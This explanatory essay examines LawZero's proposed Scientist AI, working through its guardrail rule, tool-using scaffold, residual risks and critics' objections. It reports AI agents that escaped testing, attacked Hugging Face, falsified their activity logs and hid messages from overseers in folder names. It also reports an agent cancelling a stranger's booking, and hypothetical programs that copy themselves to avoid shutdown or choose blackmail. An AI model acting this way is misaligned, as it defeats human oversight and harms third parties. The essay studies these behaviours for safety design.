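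Researchers could test a small Predictor by adapting Krueger and colleagues' guessing game, in which some wrong answers make later questions easier. They could train many copies from random weights on a fixed set of records, then release each copy into the game. They would follow LawZero's rules for one group and, in another, keep the copies that scored best after release. If wrong answers that make later questions easier became more common only in the second group, that would support the ban on selecting by results. If they also became more common in the first group as the networks grew more capable, that would be evidence against LawZero's claim while its Predictors were still small.

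## What could such a system be used for?

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues list three uses for the Predictor: helping scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and supporting research on how to build more capable AI safely. All three depend on forecasting. They use the same Predictor but differ in the code around it and the queries that code sends.

### Forecasts

Suppose a water company wants to know whether its reservoir will fall below a fifth of its capacity by September. Given the current level, the weather records and past demand, the Predictor returns a probability of 35 percent. The company can then add a possible action to the question. The probability is 12 percent if the company bans garden watering from June, and 30 percent if it waits until August. The Predictor doesn't recommend either ban, so the company's managers have to decide whether the June ban's 23-percentage-point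 reduction in risk is worth the damage to customers' lawns.

Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to question any hidden statement behind the number, such as "the dry spell will last into July", and get more detail, as scientists do when they review each other's work. They don't expect every answer to be fully explainable, because they expect the Predictor to use quick, intuitive estimates, as a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water still does in daily life.

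### Hypotheses and experiments

The 2025 proposal describes science as a cycle in which researchers form several theories from the data, run an experiment to help distinguish between them, and add the result to the data. The Scientist AI would help with every step, but people would run the experiments.

Suppose a manufacturer's batteries lose capacity too quickly. The Explainer, which generates possible hidden causes, produces two theories. One is that lithium metal is building up inside the cells, and the other is that the electrolyte is breaking down. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that exactly one is true. The Predictor receives each theory with the test records as context and assigns each a probability of 50 percent. The system then uses the Predictor to work out what each theory implies about some possible experiments.

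| Experiment | Chance of rapid fading if lithium is building up | Chance of rapid fading if the electrolyte is breaking down | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the cells cold | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Run the cells hot | 40% | 80% | 0.12 bits |
| Repeat the original test | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |

The last column is the *information gain*, which is how much the result would reduce uncertainty about the theories, on average. It equals the current uncertainty about the result minus the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which theory was true. In the cold test, the overall chance of rapid fading is 50 percent, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the true theory would leave 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If the cells do fade rapidly in the cold, the probability of the lithium theory rises from 50 to 90 percent.

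Real laboratories have far too many possible experiments to score one by one. Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network to propose them, using a method called GFlowNets that produces varied candidates and favors those with higher scores. A second network would learn to estimate the scores from simulated examples, so training wouldn't require tests on real batteries. For each example, the system draws an experiment, then a theory from the posterior, then a result according to that theory's predicted probabilities. The training target is the logarithm of how many times more likely the result is under that theory than overall. For the cold test and the lithium theory, this is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 nine times out of ten and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 otherwise, which averages 0.53.

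The network that proposes experiments does select its outputs for an effect, which is what people will learn from them. This goal is much narrower than keeping a bank open, but a score based only on information doesn't measure harm. For example, the most informative test of whether a chemical poisons people is to give it to them. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a guardrail to check every proposed experiment. They also worry about proposals that would tamper with the source of the information, so they would exclude tampering from the permitted experiments and treat the system's own computations as outside the world it is modeling. This part of the design is less tidy than the rest because somebody has to specify what counts as tampering.

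Most research stays within one field, so a general Scientist AI could also help train smaller predictors that cover batteries, for example, but not viruses. This would limit what anyone could do with a stolen copy of one.

### The guardrail rule

The guardrail in the 2026 safety paper by Bengio and colleagues measures how much releasing an output would raise the log-odds of a harmful event, H. If the Predictor puts the probability of H at *p*₁ with the output released and at *p*₀ with it withheld, the increase is

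Δ = ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)).

A negative Δ counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the output if Δ is at least α, a threshold that the designers choose.

Suppose the probability of H is 0.002 if the scaffold releases the output and 0.001 if it doesn't. The log-odds are −6.213 and −6.907, so Δ is about 0.69. The guardrail withholds the output if α is 0.5 and releases it if α is 1. The table gives this case and three others.

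| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Δ | Decision at α = 0.5 | Decision at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 | Withhold | Release |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.41 | Release | Release |
| 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 1.10 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | Release | Release |

In the second and third rows, the guardrail releases an output that adds ten percentage points to the risk and withholds one that adds only two in 100,000. For small risks, Δ depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two probabilities. That makes sense for rare catastrophes, where tripling the risk is alarming even if the risk stays small. It works less well for common harms, so designers might want a separate limit on how many percentage points an output can add.

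The 2025 proposal's simpler rule blocks an action if the probability of harm is above a limit. A 10 percent limit would stop the output in the second row, but it would also stop every other output in that setting, including harmless ones, because the risk there is at least 40 percent whatever the system does. The log-odds rule counts only the risk that the output adds.

The safety paper also sets a floor under the probabilities to avoid infinite log-odds. If the floor were 0.0001, both probabilities in the third row would rise to that value, Δ would be zero, and the guardrail would release the output. The choice of floor therefore also determines which risks the guardrail ignores.

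### When withholding isn't safe

The rule depends on the assumption that withholding an output is the safe option. The September 2026 paper *AI Safety* gives an example where this may be false. An AI agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the software runs a hospital's records system and H is an outage this week. Installing the patch raises the probability of an outage from 0.5 to 3 percent. Δ is then about 1.8, so the guardrail blocks the patch at either threshold. But the patch also lowers the chance that attackers will steal the records from 10 percent to 1 percent. If H is "an outage or a theft", the risk is about 10.5 percent without the patch and 4 percent with it, so Δ is zero and the guardrail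 allows the patch. The decision changes only because the designers described the harm differently, since the Predictor's estimates are the same in both cases.

For such cases, Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs a cautious default action. A car on a highway, for example, might pull over, since doing nothing wouldn't be cautious. In their 2025 proposal, they suggest handing control to a simpler AI system that is guaranteed to stay within narrower limits.

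### Checking the actions of an agent

The guardrail can also check actions that a different AI system proposes. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio argues that judging whether an action would hurt people is a prediction, so the judge doesn't need to be an agent. He thinks powerful agents will eventually get past today's relatively weak monitors. Using equally powerful agents as monitors would also be dangerous, because they might be deceptive too. He compares this to a prison, which can cope with deceptive prisoners but not with deceptive guards.

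*AI Safety* describes a recent case that a guardrail should have caught. An Australian man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person in first place. The man asked it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. The Predictor would receive the proposed command, what is known about the booking system, and a question such as "Will somebody lose their place without agreeing to it?" The probability it gives should be close to 100 percent if the command runs and much lower if it doesn't.

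Many safety rules can be read in more than one way. In the 2025 proposal, the guardrail estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading of a rule. Suppose a company forbids its agent to "expose customer data", and the agent proposes to send records to an outside accounting firm. This has a 1 percent chance of breaking the rule if "expose" means "publish", and a 60 percent chance if it means "share with anybody outside". If the first reading is 90 percent likely to be the intended one and the second 10 percent, the average risk is about 7 percent. But the probability of violating at least one reading is at least 60 percent, so the guardrail would block the action if its limit were anything lower. This method is more cautious than averaging, but it also blocks more actions that nobody would have minded.

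Bengio and colleagues also want the guardrail to reject questions whose premises have a probability below a small threshold, especially if harm could result. A conditional probability is a ratio, and estimates of it become unreliable when the denominator, the probability of the premise, is close to zero. If a premise has a probability of one in a billion and the Predictor's estimates can be off by one in a billion, the calculated risk could be almost anything from 0 to 100 percent. Someone could exploit this to get a dangerous action approved by adding an absurd assumption to the request.

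Even a perfect Predictor can't judge an action that it doesn't receive. In the OpenAI incident of 2026, in which models under test broke out and attacked Hugging Face, agents found ways to make their activity records show a different command from the one they had run. *AI Safety* says that about 7 percent of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. A guardrail that relied on those records would have assessed the wrong command. The paper recommends a separate monitor that receives copies of the agents' actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, so that the agents can't alter what it receives. Such a monitor only reports what has already happened, so preventing harm also requires the surrounding software to hold each action until the guardrail has checked it.

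The third proposed use is research on AI itself. Bengio warns that if companies use deceptive agents to design the next generation of AI systems, those agents could hide backdoors in the new systems. A Predictor could instead estimate the probability that a piece of training code contains a backdoor, or that a proposed safety method would fail at a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues would also use it to investigate whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. They think people may eventually need one to defend against a dangerous system somebody else has built.

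### Do accuracy and safety support each other?

Developers often have to give up some usefulness to make a system safer, but LawZero says that in its design "accuracy and safety reinforce one another". One reason is that underestimating a risk is a prediction error, which training penalizes.

The guardrail provides a second reason. Suppose its designers never want to release an output whose Δ is 0.5 or more according to the posterior, but the Predictor's estimates of Δ can be wrong by up to 0.3. They then have to set α to 0.2, so a harmless output with a true Δ of zero might get an estimate of 0.3 and be withheld. If the error is at most 0.05, they can set α to 0.45, and every output with a true Δ below 0.4 gets through. The more accurate Predictor provides the same protection and blocks far fewer harmless outputs.

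Both reasons depend on several conditions:

- The Predictor has to become more accurate about safety. A Predictor that improves on a million questions about chemistry and weather may be no better at noticing that a chatbot is isolating its users.
- The posterior itself has to recognize the danger, which more computing power can't ensure.
- The prior and the dataset have to be neutral. If somebody engineers the data so that a dangerous action appears safe, a more accurate Predictor will approve it more reliably.
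- Developers have to get the accuracy by permitted methods, which rule out keeping whichever version forecasts best after release.

LawZero's statement that there is "no trade-off" is too strong because of the last condition. Within the permitted methods, more accuracy should generally mean more safety. But the rules exclude some easy ways of improving a system, such as starting from an existing language model, and a competitor who ignored the rules might get a more capable system sooner. The claim also covers only harm from the Predictor's own errors, and accurate forecasts would help people who want to do harm.

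### Tools without a goal-seeking predictor

Scientists look things up, run simulations and write code. AI systems usually do such work in a loop, planning a step, taking it and then planning the next. A system that only answers questions might therefore seem of little use for research.

The reply in the 2026 safety paper is that the scaffold can do the acting. For example, suppose someone asks whether a new type of battery will last for 1,000 charges:

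1. The Predictor receives the question and returns 60 percent.
2. The scaffold asks what various searches would be likely to find, and picks the one most likely to change the answer. The Predictor can estimate this because its training data include records of earlier searches.
3. Ordinary code runs the search, after the guardrail has checked it.
4. The contextualizer records the results with their sources, such as a manufacturer's brochure that promises 2,000 charges.
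5. The scaffold adds the records to the context and asks the original question again. The Predictor now returns 64 percent, a small change because manufacturers tend to praise their own products.

The Predictor's weights don't change at any point, and it gains nothing if the search succeeds. Bengio and colleagues allow a tool only if it reduces the error on the current question, its results enter only as evidence, and using it doesn't train the Predictor to influence the world. The first condition fits a calculation or a simulation, which can bring the Predictor's answer closer to the posterior. It fits a search less well, because new documents change the posterior itself. Presumably the condition is meant to cover both, since the paper explicitly allows searches and database lookups.

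The scaffold may also need a learned component to choose among thousands of possible tools. According to the paper, this component should judge a call by whether it lowers the training loss J, not by its effect on the world. That removes one bad incentive, but tools that seem only to fetch information can still have side effects. In the OpenAI incident, according to *AI Safety*, the agents turned a service for installing software packages into a message board. OpenAI erased the board when it rebuilt the service in July, and the agents made a new one by writing messages in folder names. The scaffold's own code therefore has to limit what each tool can change, regardless of what the learned component has learned.

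This answers the objection for information gathering, but a scaffold that plans a series of searches makes the complete system an agent, with goals that people can read in its code.

### What agents can do that this system can't

By late 2026, AI agents can write research code, run it, and use the results to choose the next experiment, with little supervision. The Scientist AI will be much slower at this kind of work if people have to run every experiment. A person who takes an hour to approve and start each experiment can run eight in a working day, while an agent whose experiments take ten minutes can run 144 in 24 hours on a single machine. The extra hour hardly matters for a battery test that lasts six weeks, so the slowdown should be largest in software and AI research and much smaller in medicine or materials science, where physical tests take most of the time.

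The scaffold could recover some of that speed by running software experiments automatically, with the guardrail checking each one. But this would make it an agentic scaffold, which the formal safety argument doesn't cover. LawZero would then rely on the guardrail and the quality of the scaffold's code.

Agents also organize their own work. The OpenAI incident is an alarming example. According to *AI Safety*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, shared discoveries and divided up tasks. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. A research team would value most of these abilities. In the Scientist AI, somebody would have to write that coordination into the scaffold, and hand-written code is unlikely to adapt as well to unexpected results.

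It is hard to say how much reasoning ability a system would lose without ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning, because LawZero hasn't published a comparison with an existing agent on any research task.

Developers could avoid most of these losses by keeping the agent and using the Predictor as a guardrail to check its actions. The agent would still plan and write code at its usual speed, apart from the time the checks take and the actions they block. This is the least safe arrangement, because the agent may have goals of its own and the guardrail has to catch every serious attempt to pursue them. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues say that more research is needed on whether a guardrail could guarantee safety in that situation. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require restrictions on how developers build the agent. But this arrangement is also the easiest for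 companies to adopt, since they wouldn't have to replace their models.

### What LawZero is building

LawZero has chosen the guardrail as its first product. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported in July that the immediate goal was a tool companies could attach to existing models. The eventual product was still undecided. Catherine Saine, a vice-president at LawZero, mentioned possible partnerships with companies such as the Canadian AI developer Cohere, and said LawZero might end up with a completely new model that could compete with ChatGPT or Claude. In November, Be Giant also described the guardrail as the system's first job, and gave Claude and Gemini as examples of systems it would monitor.

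It isn't clear how closely that first product will follow the design in the safety paper. The short-term plan in the 2025 proposal is to fine-tune existing language models to estimate risks and give brief explanations, before eventually replacing them with a Scientist AI trained from scratch. A guardrail that LawZero could demonstrate in 2027 might well come from the short-term plan. It could still be useful, and might be better than current monitors, but the formal safety argument wouldn't apply to it because it would start from a model that had learned to imitate people.

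LawZero started with $40 million. In July it had about 40 employees and hoped to have 100 within a year. On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had together committed up to C$300 million. The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). With this funding and the computing resources NVIDIA donated in July, LawZero should be able to run much larger experiments than it could have a year earlier.

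The published results are still mostly theoretical. In the one experimental study on LawZero's research page, language models detected disturbances to their own internal activity. The researchers either switched off some of the activity, as developers sometimes do during training, or added random noise, as developers sometimes do when a model is in use. After a few labeled examples, the models could learn to tell the two apart. The researchers suggest that a model might use such signals to tell whether it is being trained. That matters for any guardrail that monitors another company's model, because a model that can recognize training may behave differently after release.

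The page lists no test of the guardrail rule, the experiment generator or the tool-using scaffold. LawZero says it is currently researching how to extend the design to agents. The guardrail would probably be the easiest to test soon, because researchers could replay the recorded actions of real agents, including those from the 2026 incidents, and count how many harmful and harmless actions it blocks.

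## What dangers remain even if the predictor has no goals?

The strategic forecaster in the bank example lied because it had a stake in what happened to the bank. Anyone with an honest predictor can rebuild that forecaster in a few lines of code. Suppose someone wants the bank to stay open. Their program queries the Predictor for the bank's chance of surviving the year after each possible announcement, then makes the announcement with the highest chance. The numbers here are invented.

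| Announced risk of failure | Predictor's answer: chance that the bank survives |
|---|---|
| 1% | 88% |
| 17% | 83% |
| 60% | 20% |

The program announces a 1 percent risk, although the real risk after that announcement is 12 percent. Someone who had bet against the bank would replace "highest" with "lowest" in the program, and it would announce 60 percent. The Predictor gives the same three honest answers in both cases, but the complete program is a dishonest agent.

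### From answers to actions

The same recipe works for any goal that people can put into words:

1. Propose some possible actions.
2. Ask the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve the goal.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add what happened to the context and start again.

The program chooses the action *a* that maximizes *Q*(*G* | *h*, do(*a*)), where *G* is the goal and *h* is the record of what has happened so far. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe a similar way to turn a predictor into an agent and warn that somebody might use it to make an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes.

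The Predictor only returns probabilities, so something else has to propose the plans, and the danger depends largely on which plans it proposes. A program that chooses among three announcements can do only limited harm. But if a language model proposes a million plans, some of them will have the program copy itself to another company's servers so that its owners can't switch it off. If one of those plans raises the bank's chance of survival from 88 to 89 percent, the program will choose it. The argument about instrumental subgoals then applies to the program, though still not to the Predictor.

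The wording of the goal matters too. Suppose a company's goal is that customers say their problem is solved. The Predictor might estimate that repairing the product has an 80 percent chance of success and that persuading customers nothing is wrong has a 90 percent chance. Even if both estimates were correct, the program would choose persuasion.

### A chess classifier that plays chess

A commenter on the announcement of Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal argued that the line between agents and non-agents is much less sharp than the paper suggests. The paper counts a chess program, but not an ordinary classifier, as goal-directed. The commenter pointed out that one could easily train a classifier that only rates the quality of chess moves, and that it would become a player once somebody labeled its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications".

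Suppose the classifier gives the knight move a 62 percent chance of winning, the bishop move 55 percent and the queen move 31 percent. A program that always makes the highest-rated move will move the knight. If the ratings are good enough, the program will beat most people, even though nothing inside the classifier has changed.

One reply is that the goal is now in a line of code that anybody can read. If we change "highest" to "lowest", the program plays to lose, while the classifier gives the same ratings as before. A network trained by trial and error to win has no such line, so changing its goal means retraining it. Bengio and colleagues mean this when they say in the 2026 safety paper that agency should go into explicit, audited code.

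Reading a program's goal doesn't tell us what the program will do to achieve it. Anyone can understand "win the game" without understanding why a chess program has just given up its queen. This hardly matters in chess, where the rules limit what a surprising move can do, but a program told to raise a company's profits could commit a crime that no one thought to forbid the program to commit.

The reply also depends on how developers trained the classifier. If it learned from a fixed collection of old games, nothing rewarded it for winning. If they instead let it play and kept the versions that won most often, they selected it for the consequences of its outputs, which LawZero's rules forbid. The two classifiers might give similar ratings, in which case only their training history would reveal the difference.

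Replying to the commenter, one of the paper's authors gave a personal view that placed training methods on a spectrum. At one end is a system that takes many actions per second for years and is trained on a company's stock price, which would almost certainly produce a powerful agent. Today's reinforcement learning for language models falls in the middle. At the other end, the training objective depends only on the outputs themselves and not on what they cause. A system trained that way could still become an agent, but this seems much less likely.

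The commenter accepted the spectrum and thought LawZero's proposals would push systems toward the safer end of it, but expected the protections to fail once systems had superhuman abilities. The two disagreed mostly about how likely agents are to emerge from training. The chess example can't settle that question, but it does show that a program built around a harmless component may not be harmless.

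### What the safety argument leaves out

The 2026 theorem bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor whose own errors lead to a chosen harm, but H. Bengio and colleagues say that many other dangers are outside its scope. Each breaks a different assumption.

Honest mistakes break the assumption that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a hospital asks whether two drugs are safe together, and one wrong answer could kill many patients. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a loss band get that question wrong, the dangerous fraction, R_shell, is 1 percent. In the chatbot example, where harm took 10,000 independent errors, the fraction was 10^−20,000. If training can multiply the fraction by 40, as in the earlier illustration, the theorem only limits the chance of a dangerous Predictor to 40 percent. The guardrail doesn't help because it relies on the same Predictor.

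Even a perfect Predictor would misjudge some hazards, because the data don't reveal them. In 1930 chemists promoted chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants that didn't catch fire or poison people. Scientists didn't work out that these chemicals could damage the ozone layer until 1974. A Predictor that matched the posterior for all the records available in 1930 would probably have rated them very safe. The theorem defines harm using that same posterior, P_n, so that Predictor wouldn't have counted as dangerous.

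Tampering breaks the assumption that the prior and the dataset are neutral. Contextualization gives only partial protection, because attackers might get a forged measurement recorded as fact. They could also remove records, such as every report of accidents with a certain solvent. The posterior would then underestimate the danger even though all the remaining records are true. Bengio and colleagues think that selecting data this way to achieve a particular effect would be hard, and that it is very unlikely to happen by accident. That seems plausible for a dataset drawn from the whole internet, but less so for one that a company compiles about its own products.

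Many acceptable releases can also add up to an unacceptable risk, so a guardrail that checks each release doesn't guarantee that the whole deployment is safe. A running risk budget could help, but the designers have to decide when it resets. If it resets with every conversation, a user can get around it by starting new ones. The paper makes the history of earlier questions an optional input to the guardrail, and without that history the guardrail can't detect a dangerous question that someone has split into twenty harmless ones.

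The same thing can happen across several systems, since the guarantee covers only one Predictor. Suppose ten investment funds use copies of it, and each copy's advice to sell a bond raises the log-odds of a market crash by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, all ten guardrails release the advice. If the effects simply add, the total is 2, which multiplies the odds of a crash by about 7. Each guardrail estimates only what its own release would change while the rules for everything else stay the same, so even accurate estimates could miss the combined effect. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work whether the safety properties still hold when Predictors interact.

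People also have to choose H, the definition of harm, and they may choose badly. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the whole alignment problem, but that H doesn't have to be that good because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it. This is reasonable as long as nothing is searching for gaps in H. If H covers injuries and deaths but not blackmail, nothing makes an honest Predictor favor outputs that help with blackmail. But a program that searches a million plans for the one most likely to achieve a goal will select blackmail if that works best, because the guardrail won't block it. The choice of H therefore matters much more for the last exclusion, agents built on top of the Predictor.

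### Misuse

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user asks whether a series of steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55 percent chance of working. The system then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would lead to an outcome its designers have marked as harmful, so it returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

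This protection is in the code around the Predictor, so anybody who could query the Predictor directly would get its 55 percent. Someone who stole the weights could change one step at a time and keep each change that raised the number, much as the program in the bank example picked its announcement. LawZero says its training produces neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but acknowledges that it doesn't produce a saint either. The Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it has no preference about whether anybody follows the principle.

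Even an intact guardrail might leak information. Telling a user that a recipe has a 1 percent chance of working does little harm, so the guardrail would often allow that answer and refuse only when the recipe is promising. A user who gets numbers for bad recipes and a refusal for a good one can tell them apart. In principle, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one recipe among a million. Refusing every question on the subject, whatever the answer would be, would prevent this, but the system would then also refuse doctors and safety inspectors, and designers would have to list the forbidden subjects in advance.

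The hardest cases are those in which the operator misuses the system. Bengio and colleagues want the theorem to cover harms that include the concentration of economic, computing or political power in a single actor. But whoever runs the system writes H, the definition of harm, and sets the threshold. A government that wanted to find its opponents could leave persecution out of the definition.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control, because he now sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. He added that people who want AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail and tell the system to fend for itself. The 2025 proposal relies on guardrails, security around the system, and law to defend against misuse, but only the guardrails are part of the system's design.

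### Other people's agents

Even if nobody misuses the Predictor, other people can still build agents. Yudkowsky raised this objection in 2016, long before LawZero, when he asked how people would use a question-answering AI to avert the consequences of somebody else building a more agentic one. He also suggested that a system that only outputs probabilities, and never searches for the best course of action, might be bad at deciding what to think about next and fall behind competitors that do this better. It would then be "much like a rock", safe but useless.

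The essayist Gwern Branwen made an economic version of the argument. He predicted that "tool AIs", which only compute answers for people, would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents, which act and learn from their actions. Users would therefore have a reason to replace their tools with agents or turn their tools into agents.

The agents' advantage comes partly from experiments. Suppose hospital records show that patients who receive a certain drug die more often than those who don't. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. More records of the same kind might never settle the question, but a trial that assigned the drug at random would. LawZero's Predictor isn't limited to correlations, because it can learn from trials that people have already run and from new ones they run for it. But an agent that can run its own experiments,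 at least on a computer, doesn't have to wait for people to run them.

Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the 2025 proposal, has complained that people often confuse the claim that safe non-agentic AI is hard to build with the claim that somebody else will surely build agentic AI. In his view, they assert the first and then, when challenged, defend the second. He accepts that agents may be more capable, which would make it hard to finish a safe system before other people build dangerous ones. But he also thinks agents could be less useful, because they may be misaligned and reinforcement learning may be harder than other kinds of training.

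The two claims call for different responses. If no one can make a powerful predictor safe, research on the Scientist AI is a waste of money. If the only problem is other people's agents, the research becomes more urgent, and so does regulation. MacDermott suggests building an oracle and asking it how to avoid the risk from those agents. An oracle might predict whether a proposed treaty would hold, or which experiments would expose a deceptive model. But people would have to build it before the agents became too powerful to stop, and then act on its answers.

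Yudkowsky's rock-like system is an example of the first claim, since its own design makes it fail. Branwen's argument supports the second. It gives a reason to expect people to build agents, but it doesn't imply that a tool AI would be unsafe or useless. By late 2026 the leading AI companies were selling agents as their main products, so Branwen was right at least about the demand for them.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics also worry the Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because the most advanced AI is improving so quickly and costs so much to match. He also described how many safety researchers decide what to work on. If current practices carry a 50 percent risk of disaster and better patches could reduce it to 10 percent, the patches would remove 40 percentage points of risk, and a perfect new design could remove only another 10.

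Bengio replied that the two efforts aren't mutually exclusive and that he finds even a 1 percent risk unacceptable. The calculation also assumes that the patches would work. Bengio compares today's methods to a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing. If he is right, the patches may produce much less than the 40-point gain.

### Guardrails and regulation

In a talk in April 2025, Bengio responded to the competition from agents by proposing that non-agentic systems monitor other people's agents and by calling for regulation. The cost of monitoring would depend on how capable the monitor has to be. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that training a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing bill. He also told 80,000 Hours that a monitor may need less computing power than the agent because it specializes in predicting harm. But his main criticism of today's small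 monitors is that a smarter agent could find their weaknesses, and a Scientist AI that used less computing power than the agent might have the same problem. It would at least be unlikely to share the agent's goals. Wiblin pointed out that this independence is valuable even if the monitor is less intelligent than the agent, particularly now that companies have begun using a model to monitor itself.

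A guardrail protects only against agents whose owners install it, so regulation may be needed to require it. Bengio argues that companies take risks because a company that put safety first would be unable to keep up with its competitors. Similarly, governments hesitate to regulate because they fear giving other countries an advantage. He thinks a demonstrably safe and competitive way to build AI would ease both problems, because companies would want to use it and governments could require it without giving up the benefits of AI.

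Bengio would also like to see a treaty under which countries promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate one another. A coalition of perhaps ten governments could fund the most advanced systems, so that no single government controlled them. Wiblin objected that such a coalition could oppress the rest of the world, or that one member might seize control of it. He also noted that companies, unlike governments, have no armies. Bengio suggested starting with democracies and agreeing on the rules at the start, but he didn't claim that this would guarantee success.

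Companies and governments want proof that the design works before they pay for a large version, but a small version may not convince them. LawZero intends to start with two kinds of experiments. It would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It would also fine-tune a larger existing model, which costs much less but loses the mathematical guarantee. Both experiments should show whether deception falls as training continues.

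Measuring how much ability the models lose is harder. LawZero's researchers found that most of the open models they looked at score lower on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that developers had fitted those models too closely to the benchmarks. A drop after LawZero's own training would therefore be weak evidence that training for honesty reduces ability.

Bengio expects the finished system to be at least as capable as ordinary models, because it would learn causes that stay the same when circumstances change, and because its explanations would have to be logically consistent, like the steps of a proof. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were true. Bengio replied that companies were preoccupied with short-term competition and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He published it in July 2026, so the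 second explanation no longer applies.

### LawZero's own agents

LawZero hasn't ruled out building agents. When Bengio launched it in 2025, he already wanted to explore how a trustworthy non-agentic system could be the foundation for safe agents. By April 2026 this had become the next step in the research program after the guardrail, and in July LawZero described agentic extensions as a direction of its current research. It doesn't appear to have published the design, so the main description is the one Bengio gave to 80,000 Hours.

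The agent would query the Predictor for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. Suppose one plan has a 95 percent chance of success and a 4 percent chance of causing harm, while a second has an 85 percent chance of success and a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm. If success and harm are independent, the probability of achieving both goals is 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912 for the first plan and 0.85 × 0.999 = 0.849 for the second. An agent that maximized this probability would choose the first plan, which is 40 times as likely to cause harm. The agent therefore still needs a guardrail, such as a separate 1 percent limit on the probability of harm, which would exclude the first plan.

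A guardrail is much less reliable when an agent searches for plans that get past it. Suppose the agent considers 100,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous, and the guardrail has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each dangerous one. On average, one dangerous plan gets through. If the agent picked at random among the plans that pass, it would choose a dangerous one about once in 100,000 attempts. Now suppose the dangerous plans work better than all the safe ones because they involve cheating. With the same guardrail, the agent then chooses a dangerous plan whenever at least one gets through, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

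Bengio says that a fully adversarial contest is hopeless, because no neural network makes a perfect guardrail and a separately trained agent could learn to find its errors. He proposes using one network as both agent and guardrail, and training it so that the agent doesn't optimize too hard where the harm predictions are uncertain. If this caught 99 of every 100 dangerous plans that would otherwise slip through, the 63 percent in the example would drop to about 1 percent. A search that found 10,000 dangerous plans instead of 100 would bring it back to 63 percent, so limiting how hard the agent searches matters as much as the uncertainty estimates.

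Bengio expects a guarantee that such an agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving any goal that is both harmful and difficult. His argument is hard to judge until he publishes it, and the existing theorem won't carry over unchanged. If the agent only queries a finished Predictor, the theorem still applies to the Predictor, but not to a program that searches through the Predictor's answers. If LawZero instead trains the network to choose actions that achieve users' goals, that training could reintroduce the kind of signal that the theorem's supporting argument excludes, even if those goals have nothing to do with H.

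According to Bengio, the agent wouldn't need conventional reinforcement learning. It could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without receiving a reward for its own results. To benefit from its own experience, though, it would need retraining or fine-tuning on new records. If this happens once a year with a new dataset, the agent's actions are clearly separate from its training. That separation is much harder to maintain if a company updates the agent every night with the results of the day's work, because the agent's actions then help determine what it learns next.
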